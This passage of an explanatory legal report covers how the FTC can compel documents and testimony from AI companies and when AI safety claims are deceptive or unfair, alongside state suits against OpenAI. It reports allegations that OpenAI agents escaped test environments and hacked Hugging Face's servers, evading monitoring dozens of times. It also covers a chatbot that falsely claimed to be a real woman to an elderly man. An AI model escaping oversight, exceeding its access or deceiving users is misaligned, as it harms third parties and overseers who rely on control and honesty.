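When the report appears, it may not show which company did what, because the FTC told recipients that it would publish confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. Parents might learn, for example, how much time teenagers spend with companion chatbots across the industry, but not which app they spend the most time on.

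### Requests from senators and advocacy groups

On 9 February 2026 Senators Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), asked Ferguson to look beyond children and examine how chatbots affect older adults and people with disabilities.

They described the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had suffered a stroke some years earlier. He was fatally injured in 2025 on his way to meet a chatbot he believed was a real woman. The chatbot had repeatedly told him it was real and given him a false address.

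The senators also found a gap in the study. The commissioners had named "children and the elderly" as vulnerable groups in their resolution, but the orders put everyone aged 25 or over into a single age group. A company could therefore answer in full without separating an 80-year-old's use from a 30-year-old's. The senators asked the FTC for a staff briefing by 27 February and asked it to consider widening the study. There is no public sign that it has done so.

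In the letter, the senators also raised fraud, citing FBI figures that older Americans reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to it in 2024. That total covers all kinds of fraud, so it doesn't show how much chatbots contributed, but the senators argued that generative AI helps scammers work on a larger scale and sound more convincing.

In January 2025 three advocacy groups filed a 67-page complaint with the FTC against Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika. According to Mills, they accused it of deceptive marketing, fake testimonials and manipulative efforts to sell paid features to vulnerable users. The FTC did not include Luka in its study eight months later. Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, fined the company €5 million in May 2025, partly because Luka did too little to check users' ages.

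OpenAI also faced a complaint, *In re OpenAI* (2024), which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, filed with the FTC on 29 October 2024. EPIC has filed similar complaints for years, including one in 2016 against the toy maker Genesis Toys and the speech technology company Nuance.

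## How can the FTC make AI companies hand over documents and testify?

The FTC can serve an AI company with a civil investigative demand, which requires it to produce documents, answer written questions or send people to testify. The company doesn't have to be guilty of anything to receive one. If it ignores the demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the company faces punishment only if it disobeys that order. The legal test for getting an order is easy for the FTC to meet, so companies have good reason to negotiate over what they provide.

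### How the FTC issues a demand

The FTC's power to demand documents and testimony comes from Section 20 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. § 57b–1). The agency may send a demand to anyone it has reason to believe may hold information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. This threshold is much lower than the one for bringing charges. For example, the FTC could send Hugging Face a demand about the break-in by OpenAI's models without suspecting Hugging Face of wrongdoing.

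FTC staff can't issue a demand on their own. The commissioners must first pass a resolution that authorises compulsory demands on a subject, and a commissioner must then sign each demand. In November 2023 they voted 3-0 for a resolution on AI. According to the FTC, it lasts ten years and covers investigations of products that use AI, are said to be made with it or are said to detect it. Staff therefore don't need a new vote for each AI company. The FTC has not said which resolution it used for the 2026 demands, but it was most likely this one.

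Each demand must state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law may apply, but this statement can be very general. Under the FTC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2023), a copy of the resolution is enough to notify a company of the investigation's purpose. A company may therefore learn the subject of the investigation without learning what staff suspect.

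The demand must also describe the documents clearly enough for the company to identify them, and allow a reasonable time to gather them. The due date is called the "return date". The rules define documents to include almost any electronic data, and the FTC can demand electronic media for testing or sampling. At an AI company, this could cover logs of an agent's actions, safety test results and arguably a copy of the model.

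When the company hands over its documents, someone who knows the facts must swear that it has produced everything the demand covers. The company must also answer written questions under oath or give its reasons for objecting.

### Negotiating and objecting

A company must meet FTC staff, in person or by phone, within 14 days of receiving a demand. It must bring people who understand its records to discuss what exists and how hard it would be to find. When the FTC modernised its rules, it proposed requiring companies to hold this meeting before they could formally challenge a demand, according to the Federal Register (2012).

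Senior staff can narrow a demand or allow more time. Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* describes how staff narrowed a demand to the American Academy of Pediatrics, one of the medical nonprofits that received demands in January 2026. They agreed that several requests with no time limit would go back only to 2015. Staff can also attach conditions. According to a companion order by Ferguson with the same title, they offered to extend the deadline for the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH) if, among other things, it gave up its right to file a formal challenge, but WPATH filed one anyway.

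That challenge is a petition to quash (cancel) or limit the demand. The company files it with the FTC, not a court, and the commissioners rule on it. The petition is due within 20 days of service or by the return date, whichever comes first. The commissioners normally consider only objections that the company raised with FTC staff, and they have 40 days to rule. Until they do, the company can withhold the disputed material but must comply with the rest of the demand.

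A company that files a petition also loses some privacy, because the petition and the ruling go on the public record, except for any parts the FTC agrees to keep confidential. The Endocrine Society's *Petition to Quash or Limit Civil Investigative Demand*, for instance, includes the demand as an exhibit. If OpenAI or Anthropic filed a similar petition, competitors and lawyers suing the company might be able to read what the FTC asked.

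### An illustrative timeline

The table below shows how the ordinary time limits would apply to a demand served on 14 October 2026, if the return date is later than 3 November and staff grant no extensions. It is an illustration, not the actual schedule for OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2026 | The FTC serves the demand. |
| 28 October | Last day for the company to meet staff. |
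| 3 November | Last day for the company to file a petition to quash or limit the demand. |
| 14 December | Last day for the commissioners to rule on a petition filed on 3 November. The fortieth day is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday. |
| After the return date | The FTC can go to court if the company has not complied. |

In this example, a company that filed its petition on the last day might still be waiting for a ruling in early December. FTC staff can also extend the filing deadline, so OpenAI or Anthropic could still file a petition.

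The FTC has no deadline for finishing an investigation. However, a company that receives no written message from FTC staff for 12 months no longer has to preserve material for the investigation, even if the FTC never announces that the matter is closed. OpenAI's duty to preserve material for the demand it received in 2023 may have ended this way, but outsiders don't know when staff last wrote to the company.

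### Testimony under oath

A demand for testimony gives a date, time and place. The witness normally testifies in a federal court district where they live, work or can be found. The hearing is private, but the witness can bring a lawyer. An FTC investigator puts the witness under oath and a stenographer records the answers. The witness can later read the transcript and correct it, but must give reasons for any changes.

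A witness can refuse to answer only by claiming a constitutional or other legal right, such as the privilege against self-incrimination or the confidentiality of legal advice. An executive can't refuse just because the answer would be embarrassing or reveal a business secret. If a witness claims the privilege against self-incrimination, the FTC can ask the Attorney General to approve an order compelling the testimony in return for immunity.

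The FTC can also require testimony from a company as a whole. The demand lists the topics, and the company chooses one or more people to speak for it. They must testify about what the company knows or could reasonably find out, and their answers bind the company. This could be useful after a safety incident. A chief executive might truthfully say they never saw the logs, but a company witness would have to prepare to answer questions about them.

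It isn't clear from Curi's account whether the demands of 26 October named particular Anthropic executives or let the company choose its own witnesses.

### What a court asks

If a company refuses to comply, the FTC can petition a federal district court where the company is based or does business to enforce its demand. The FTC can also serve demands on foreign companies, and the federal court in Washington, D.C., can enforce them if the company has enough connection with the United States. The company can appeal a final order, but if it disobeys one, the court can punish it for contempt.

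The basic test comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, a 1950 Supreme Court case about salt producers that refused to report on whether they were obeying an earlier FTC order. A court will enforce a demand that meets three conditions:

- **Authority.** The inquiry must be one that the agency has the power to make. An investigation into whether an AI company misled or injured consumers would normally qualify, because Section 5 covers both.
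- **Definiteness.** The demand must not be too vague. A request for "all documents about safety" might be open to attack, while a request for reports on a particular model's escape from a test would be much safer.
- **Reasonable relevance.** The material must bear on the investigation. Courts have accepted the FTC's own view of relevance unless it is "obviously wrong", according to decisions that Ferguson quotes in the WPATH ruling.

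None of these conditions requires the FTC to show that the company probably broke the law. The Supreme Court compared the agency's power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a violation or because it wants assurance that there isn't one. OpenAI might argue, for example, that the Hugging Face break-in harmed no consumers. That could be a good defence if the FTC sued, but it is a poor reason to withhold documents that would help show whom the incident affected.

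A company can also argue that a demand is too burdensome, but it has to show that compliance would seriously disrupt its normal business. The American Academy of Pediatrics submitted a statement in which its head of information technology called a search of its electronic messages "extremely laborious". Ferguson rejected the argument because the statement did not estimate the time or staff needed. A large AI company would probably find it even harder to show that a document request would seriously disrupt its business, though it might persuade FTC staff to drop some costly searches.

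Ferguson was ruling on demands from the agency he leads, so his orders are not neutral evidence of how a judge would decide. The court decisions he relies on favour the FTC but don't protect every demand. In May 2026 a federal judge paused two of the agency's demands to medical groups because they were likely retaliation for protected speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026). A company may therefore be able to resist a demand by challenging the FTC's motives, but not by claiming innocence.

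### How 6(b) orders differ

The 6(b) orders that the FTC used for the 2025 chatbot study differ from civil investigative demands in several ways:

| | Civil investigative demand | 6(b) order |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | To find out whether someone broke the law | To learn how companies or an industry work |
| **Recipients** | Any person or legal entity that may have relevant information | People and businesses whose activities affect commerce, with exceptions such as banks |
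| **Use of answers** | Evidence for a possible case | Usually a study or report, though the answers can also guide enforcement |
| **Penalty for silence** | None until a court orders the company to comply, then possible contempt | A daily penalty after a notice of default and 30 more days, or a court order to comply |

A company that ignores a 6(b) order can therefore owe money sooner than one that ignores a civil investigative demand. Congress set the daily penalty at $100, and inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred dollars. That is trivial for a company such as Alphabet, so a court order is the more serious threat.

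OpenAI and Anthropic had already received 6(b) orders in January 2024, along with Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. The FTC wanted to know whether big technology companies' investments in AI developers were weakening competition. It asked for the investment agreements and for details such as who had a say in product releases. The companies had 45 days to respond. The FTC described the orders as a way to understand the market, but said findings from such studies could inform its future actions.

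The agency's rules allow only civil investigative demands, not 6(b) orders, in investigations of unfair or deceptive practices. But if staff read something worrying in a company's answers to a 6(b) study, they can open an investigation and demand the underlying documents. For example, if a company advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers but reported in the 2025 chatbot study that its tests had found a danger to them, staff could demand the test results and emails about the advertisements.

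Staff could also send civil investigative demands as part of the chatbot study, because the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* lists Section 20 as a source of legal authority.

### Trade secrets, dangerous information and legal advice

AI companies closely guard their training methods, model designs and test results, but they can't withhold documents from the FTC just because the documents contain trade secrets or are covered by a nondisclosure agreement with a business partner. Under the FTC's rules, a company may hold back or black out material only if the material is legally privileged, is protected as lawyers' preparation for a case, or falls under an exemption in a statute.

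The law limits what the FTC can do with the material it collects. An official called a custodian takes charge of it, and FTC staff may use it only for official purposes. Section 21 of the FTC Act exempts it from public-records requests, and another part of the act bars the agency from publishing trade secrets. But the FTC can share the material with federal and state law-enforcement agencies that agree to keep it confidential, which could include the states that are suing OpenAI. Congress can also ask for it. If the FTC sues, some of the documents may become evidence, although a company can ask the judge to seal sensitive parts.

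**Security-sensitive test results.** A report on how a model broke into another company's systems might help someone repeat the attack, so a leak from the FTC could harm people outside the company. The rules contain no general exemption for such material, so the company's best option is usually to negotiate over how FTC staff see it. Under the statute, a company makes documents available for inspection and copying at its main place of business unless the two sides agree on another place. A company could propose that staff read the most dangerous details on a secure computer in its offices and take away only a summary, though staff would not have to accept the summary.

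A company can withhold confidential communications in which it sought or received legal advice as privileged, but it must give the FTC a log of them, including each document's date, authors and recipients, and the facts that support the claim of privilege. After a safety incident, companies often ask lawyers to direct the internal inquiry. The lawyers' analysis may be privileged, but the facts of what the model did are not. An engineer's ordinary incident report doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer received a copy.

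A company that accidentally hands over a privileged document can ask for it back if it took reasonable care and acted promptly. FTC staff must then return, destroy or set aside the document while the two sides settle the claim. Such mistakes seem likely because tens of thousands of possible incidents are under review.

### Must a nonprofit evaluator answer?

METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would probably have to answer a civil investigative demand even if the FTC couldn't sue it. Section 20 lets the agency send demands to any "legal entity", a broader category than the corporations it can sue. The FTC has relied on this difference for years. In a 2010 decision that Ferguson cites, the commissioners concluded that they could demand material from a group outside their enforcement power if the material would help them investigate businesses within that power.

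Ferguson also argues that the FTC may investigate whether a nonprofit really is one. This would let the agency ask about METR's finances and its relationships with AI companies, as well as about OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The American Academy of Pediatrics disputes such a broad reading. In a February 2026 lawsuit, it argued that the FTC had exceeded its authority by investigating a nonprofit's noncommercial speech on science and policy, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission*.

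That argument would be weaker for METR if the FTC asked only for test results and correspondence about a commercial model, because METR would then be a witness in an investigation of someone else. It would be stronger if the agency demanded drafts of METR's published research or asked why METR had criticised a company. A small nonprofit might also have a better claim of undue burden than OpenAI, but it would need to show how much staff time the search would take and what work it would have to stop.

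A nonprofit evaluator such as METR would have more room to object to a 6(b) order than to a civil investigative demand. The statute behind 6(b) orders, 15 U.S.C. § 46, refers to "persons, partnerships, and corporations" and lacks the broader phrase about other legal entities in Section 20, which authorizes civil investigative demands. A civil investigative demand is therefore the safer choice if the FTC wants evidence from METR.

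## When is a claim about an AI product deceptive?

An AI company can break the ban on deceptive practices without meaning to and without hurting anyone. Making a factual claim without good evidence is usually enough. The FTC has brought deception cases against several sellers of AI products, mostly over performance claims that it could check. It would find it harder to bring such a case over what companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish about testing their models, because ordinary users may never read it.

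### The FTC's three-part test

The FTC set out the test in its Policy Statement on Deception, an October 1983 letter to Congress. The letter is not a law, and two commissioners dissented from it. But the agency attached it to a decision the following year, and a federal appeals court later cited it with approval, according to a legal outline from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2025).

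In the letter, the FTC (1983) said it would look for three things:

1. A company said something, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers it is likely to mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is "material", which means that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

A claim only has to be likely to mislead, so the FTC doesn't need to find someone who believed it or show that anyone lost money.

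A claim can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most people understand it correctly. A company isn't responsible for every foolish misreading, however. The FTC's example is that a baker can sell "Danish pastry" made in the United States, even if a few people think it comes from Denmark. If a company aims a product at a particular group, such as children or people who are seriously ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim. A companion app for teenagers could therefore mislead its audience with a statement that wouldn't mislead a software engineer.

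Materiality is often the easiest element to show. The FTC presumes it for explicit claims and for claims that significantly involve health or safety, although a company can offer evidence to the contrary.

### What counts as a claim

An express claim is one the company states outright, such as "our detector is 95% accurate". An implied claim is one that consumers reasonably draw from the whole advertisement. For example, the label on Listerine mouthwash once had the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a mention of colds and sore throats, and the FTC concluded that the label implied Listerine could prevent colds. Similarly, a chatbot maker that puts "ages 12 and up" next to a safety badge might imply that it has checked how the chatbot treats 12-year-olds. If an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement, the FTC may need a consumer survey or expert testimony to prove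 it.

A company can also deceive people by omitting a fact they need to avoid being misled, but it doesn't have to disclose everything consumers might like to know. For instance, a chatbot maker could normally keep a failed test private, but probably not if it advertised the chatbot as safe in the specific way the test had disproved.

**Evidence.** Consumers usually assume that a company has grounds for its factual claims. The FTC therefore treats an advertisement as deceptive if the company did not have a "reasonable basis" for its claims before making them. How much evidence the company needs depends partly on the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. Safety claims need strong support. In 1972 the FTC ruled against the tyre maker Firestone, which had advertised "The Safe Tire" and described how it tested and inspected its products.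 The FTC interpreted the advertising as a claim that every tyre was free of defects, and said it required "scrupulous accuracy" in safety claims.

**Boasts.** The FTC generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary people don't take seriously, which lawyers call puffery. "The world's most delightful assistant" would probably count as puffery. But a boast can lose this protection if it makes specific claims more believable. The FTC rejected a puffery defence from a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase supported other exaggerated claims about how well the antenna worked.

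**Disclaimers.** Fine print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline, since many people never read it. Even a disclaimer that people see may fail if the rest of the message contradicts it. Listerine's maker said the mouthwash couldn't absolutely prevent colds but then promised fewer of them, and the FTC decided the disclaimer didn't correct the false message.

### Why the FTC doesn't have to prove intent

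To prove deception, the FTC doesn't have to show that a company knew its claim was false, because none of the three elements concerns the seller's state of mind. In an ordinary fraud case, the person suing usually has to show that the seller knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. But a mistaken claim misleads buyers just as much as a lie does, and the FTC usually aims to stop the claim rather than punish the person who made it.

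Developers often can't predict how an AI model will behave, but not knowing is not a defence to a deception charge. Admitting it may even help the FTC if the company had promised that the model wouldn't behave that way and had never checked.

Evidence of intent can still make a case easier. The FTC presumes that a reading of an advertisement is reasonable if the company intended that reading, and that a claim is material if the company knew or should have known it was false. The marketing materials and incident records that the FTC demanded in October 2026, according to Curi, could supply such evidence.

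### The FTC's AI advertising cases

The table below gives five settled cases about AI products. The descriptions of what went wrong are the FTC's allegations, which no court tested.

| Company and date of first announcement | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, September 2024 | Its chatbot was "the world's first robot lawyer". | The company never tested whether the chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. | $193,000, a notice to past subscribers and no more such claims without evidence |
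| Evolv, November 2024 | Its AI scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items. | The scanners missed some weapons and flagged harmless things such as laptops. | No payment, but some schools could cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision, December 2024 | Its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. | The company lacked evidence and had trained the software on far fewer faces than it said. | No payment, and no more such claims without reliable testing |
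| accessiBe, January 2025 | Its AI tool could make any website meet standards for disabled users. | The tool often failed, and the company presented paid reviews as independent. | $1 million and no more unsupported claims |
| Workado, April 2025 | Its detector identified AI-written text with 98% accuracy. | The detector was right only 53% of the time on general writing. | No payment, but a notice to customers and a duty to keep evidence for its claims |

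DoNotPay said people could use its service to sue for assault without a lawyer and to produce valid legal documents. These specific claims about what the product could do made the company's slogan, which might otherwise look like a boast nobody would take literally, sound more like a fact. The case was one of a group of AI cases that also produced an order against Rytr, which the FTC has since set aside.

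Evolv's customers included schools, and the FTC alleged that its scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The case shows that the FTC can act for organisations that buy a product as well as for individuals. That would matter in a case against OpenAI or Anthropic, because businesses are more likely than teenagers to ask how an AI company manages security.

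The Workado case shows that a good benchmark score on one kind of text doesn't support an advertising claim about all kinds. A chatbot maker could make the same mistake by testing a model on medical exam questions and then advertising it as reliable for medical advice. Real patients leave out symptoms and misunderstand questions, and the model has to answer them without a list of options to choose from.

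The FTC has also applied the test to promises about money. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold software that it said could replace human sales staff. The FTC alleged that the company misled small businesses about how much they could earn and whether they could get refunds, and that some lost as much as $250,000.

All these cases concern what a product does for its buyer. None settles whether a company deceives consumers by breaking a promise about how it tests unreleased models.

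### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general are now trying to apply similar rules to OpenAI, which makes the most widely used chatbot. On 14 October 2026, the day the FTC sent its document demands, eight of them sued the company under state consumer protection laws. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separately in their own courts. But the suits are coordinated, with the same lawyers and long identical passages in the complaints.

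The states' main argument is that OpenAI said ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege that the chatbot has helped or encouraged people to harm themselves or others, given dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of creating a false appearance of safety through its nonprofit origins, its app's age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They further allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

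The states also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa has brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The suits therefore cover both companion-style chatbots that may harm young people and agents that get out of control, two subjects the FTC has so far approached separately.

OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wanted policies that covered the whole AI industry. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI pointed to its minimum age of 13 and safeguards meant to reduce teenagers' exposure to self-harm and explicit content. OpenAI said teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average doesn't show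 how long the heaviest users spend, and they may be the teenagers most at risk.

A deception claim against OpenAI depends on whether the company led people to expect more safety than it could provide. Its statement that no system is perfect is a weaker answer to that claim than to an accusation of failing to prevent every harm, and would be reasonable if the states had accused it only of the latter.

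The eight suits are part of a longer series of state actions:

- On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarises the claim that the company aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous advice.
- On 12 June New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, reports that it covered advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, consumer and health data, and the treatment of minors and older people. New York and California lead the inquiry, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI said it was cooperating, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) records.
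- On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face break-in. They told OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly, according to a press release from the Iowa Attorney General.
- On 16 November California sued OpenAI over that break-in and similar incidents.

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the eight states sued separately so that each could use its own law (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Those laws resemble Section 5 but aren't identical. Arizona's courts may use the FTC's interpretations as a guide. In Kansas, parts of the law on false claims apply only if the company knew or had reason to know that the claim was untrue. OpenAI could therefore win in one state and lose in another on the same facts.

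State rulings would not bind the FTC or a federal court, but the cases could produce evidence the FTC lacks, such as surveys of how parents understand OpenAI's safety claims. They also give the FTC a reason to wait to see how judges respond.

### What chatbot makers claim

The FTC is more cautious about bringing deception cases over cheap, frequently bought products that people can easily judge for themselves. Chatbots only partly fit that description. Users can easily tell whether a chatbot writes dull emails, but it is much harder to tell whether its medical advice is sound, what happens to their conversations afterwards or how the company tests its models.

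**Accuracy.** The states accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable", according to Bernard and Hendrix. Selling a chatbot that makes mistakes isn't deceptive if the company is honest about them, and ChatGPT displays a reminder that it can make mistakes. The reminder is stronger than most fine print because users see it as they chat, but it is also very general. For example, if OpenAI advertised ChatGPT for health questions knowing that it often got doses wrong, the reminder might not be enough. The FTC could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot that its maker advertised as politically neutral.

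**Safety for children.** Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of an OpenAI page on parental controls that includes the phrase "Built with safety in mind", according to News From The States. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) responds, "Not so." On its own, the phrase is vague and describes the company's intentions more than results. It looks more like a factual claim on a page for parents deciding whether to let a child use the product. A statement that parents will receive an alert if their child is in distress would be much easier to test, since the FTC could check how often the alerts work.

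An age rating is also a claim. If a company tells an app store that its chatbot is suitable for 12-year-olds, parents can reasonably assume that the company had some basis for choosing that age.

**Privacy.** Promises about data, such as a promise not to train models on deleted chats, are usually the easiest to check. Omissions are harder to judge. For example, a chatbot may invite people to confide in it while the company mentions only in a long policy that staff may read the conversations. Arizona alleges in its lawsuit that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to Levy. If that is true, ChatGPT's messages would be part of the overall impression that OpenAI gives its users.

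**Safety policies and pledges.** AI companies publish documents on how they test models and when they would delay a release. Some statements in these documents describe current practice, such as "we monitor our agents during testing", and can be false like any other claim. Others are promises, and breaking one isn't always deceptive, because the company may have meant to keep it and then run out of money or changed its plans. The FTC would have a better case if the company never intended to keep the promise, had no realistic way to do so, or kept advertising it after abandoning it. The company's intentions can therefore matter for a promise, even though the FTC doesn't have to prove intent for a statement of fact.

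One example is the states' complaint about OpenAI's pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The pledge could mislead people if OpenAI kept using it to reassure them when it had no plan to deliver. Missing the target would, on its own, be much weaker evidence of deception.

### Is the White House accord enforceable?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the controls are meant, among other things, to keep models from hacking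 into other systems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Duball notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. The FTC's investigation became public the next day (Ruberry, 2026, *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms*).

The FTC can't enforce the accord as law, but it could act against a company that misled consumers about following it. Privacy Shield, a former programme for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States, is a precedent. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC brought cases against some companies that falsely claimed to be members.

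The FTC would have a straightforward deception case against an AI company that told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place. A company that has only been slow to hire an auditor would be much harder to pursue, especially if it never gave customers a date.

### Do consumers rely on safety policies?

A company might admit that a statement in its safety policy was wrong but argue that it made no difference to consumers. Most people choose a chatbot because it is useful, cheap or already on their phone. They are unlikely to read dozens of pages about test environments first, and those pages are often written for researchers, investors and governments. The details may not concern the product they use. If an unreleased model breaks into another company's computers, a person who asks ChatGPT for recipes may be just as safe as before.

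The company could also argue that a policy document isn't advertising. The FTC's (2016) guidance on disguised advertisements covers only commercial speech, and a research paper or a contribution to public debate may not count as commercial speech.

The FTC has several answers to the argument that safety policies don't affect customers. It presumes that explicit claims and safety claims are material, so the company would have to produce evidence that consumers don't care about them. Consumers can also learn about a policy without reading it, through news reports, interviews, app store pages or a salesperson. Business customers may read the policy closely before they give an AI agent access to their systems. And when a company mentions its safety policies in its marketing, that suggests they affect customers.

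The FTC's case would probably be weak if a false statement appeared only in a technical document, and much stronger if the company repeated it on a product page or in a sales presentation. A survey could show whether people would have chosen another chatbot if they had known the truth.

### An example: the test system that was online

Suppose an AI company's product page says, "We test every model in isolation." An engineer later discovers that one test system was connected to the internet for three weeks, and that a model used the connection to enter another company's server. Nobody at the AI company had known about the connection.

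FTC staff would first consider what the sentence means to a reasonable customer. "In isolation" probably means that a model can't reach outside computers during a test, and "every" allows no exceptions. The claim was therefore false for that model, even though the company believed it.

Staff would then ask what evidence the company had for its claim. If the company had checked each system's connections before each test, this might have been a rare mistake, and the FTC might decide that a case wasn't worth bringing. If it had never checked, it lacked a reasonable basis for the claim when it published it, and the FTC could argue that the claim was deceptive even before anything went wrong.

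The company's position would get worse once the engineer reported the problem. If it left the sentence on its product page while it investigated, it would be repeating a claim it now knew to be false.

Finally, the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers. It might matter a great deal to a bank deciding whether to let the company's agent work on its network, but might not matter to a student who uses the free chatbot for homework.

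The wording could change the result:

| What the company published | Likely result |
|---|---|
| "We test every model in isolation, with no internet access." | This is the strongest case for the FTC, because the claim is specific and false. |
| "We design our test systems to keep models isolated." | The claim may still be true after one failure. The FTC would need to show that the design was plainly inadequate or that the company had never checked it. |
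| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | This is probably too vague to be deceptive by itself, but it could reinforce a more specific claim. |

California's suit raises almost the same issue. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and that it admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

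If California can prove those facts, OpenAI will find it hard to present the break-in as a single unexpected failure. The state would still need to connect those facts to what OpenAI promised, and it would be harder to show that OpenAI broke a promise of "robust monitoring" than a promise of no internet access.

Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that OpenAI told CNBC the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Those steps may reduce the risk of another break-in, but they don't refute the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

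## When is a risky AI product an unfair practice?

An AI company can break the ban on unfair practices even if it has promised nothing about safety. The FTC has to prove that the company's conduct causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits don't outweigh it. A companion chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm would probably be an easier case for the FTC than an AI agent that escapes from a test and does little damage.

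The three-part test is in Section 5(n) of the FTC Act. The section's opening words, quoted in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024), give the FTC "no authority" to declare a practice unfair unless the practice meets all three conditions. Congress worded the section as a limit because of a dispute over children's television.

### The children's advertising rule

The FTC's 1964 rule on cigarette advertising listed three things the agency considered when deciding whether a practice was unfair: whether it offended public policy, whether it was immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it injured consumers. The Supreme Court quoted the list with apparent approval in 1972. The FTC then claimed that any one of the three could be enough, according to a 2003 paper on the FTC's website by J. Howard Beales, who ran its Bureau of Consumer Protection at the time. On that reading, the agency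 could ban a practice as immoral without considering what consumers would lose.

In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising to children. The options included banning all advertisements aimed at children too young to understand what an advertisement is, and banning advertisements to older children for many sugary foods. The Washington Post's editorial board complained that the plan would turn the agency into a "great national nanny", according to Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026).

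Many in Congress agreed. At one point Congress refused to fund the FTC, which had to close for several days. It also barred the agency from issuing new advertising rules based on unfairness, and didn't formally reauthorise the FTC for 14 years. The agency dropped the children's rule in 1981.

By then the commissioners had already retreated. In December 1980 all five signed a letter to two senators that made consumer injury the main concern and set out the three-part test. They said the FTC had never relied on immorality alone and wouldn't do so in future. They left room for cases that rested on a very clear public policy, but Congress ruled out such cases when it put the test into the statute in 1994.

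Beales thinks the FTC then became too timid. He writes that in the 1990s it sometimes stretched the idea of deception to cover conduct that was really unfair, because it was afraid to call the conduct unfair.

This history limits what the FTC can do about companion chatbots. Even if commissioners believe that children shouldn't make friends with machines, they need evidence of injury to bring an unfairness case.

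### What is a substantial injury?

Most unfairness cases are about money, and a small loss can count if enough people suffer it. The pest-control company Orkin had sold customers lifetime protection against termites for a fixed annual fee. In 1980 it raised the fee on 207,000 contracts by about $7 a year. Few customers would have sued over $7, but together they were paying roughly $1.4 million a year more than they had agreed to. Orkin took in over $7.5 million from the increase before the FTC ruled against it in 1986.

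The same arithmetic would apply to an AI subscription. If a company charged three million subscribers $2 a month for a feature they had not agreed to buy, each year they would lose $24 apiece, or $72 million in total.

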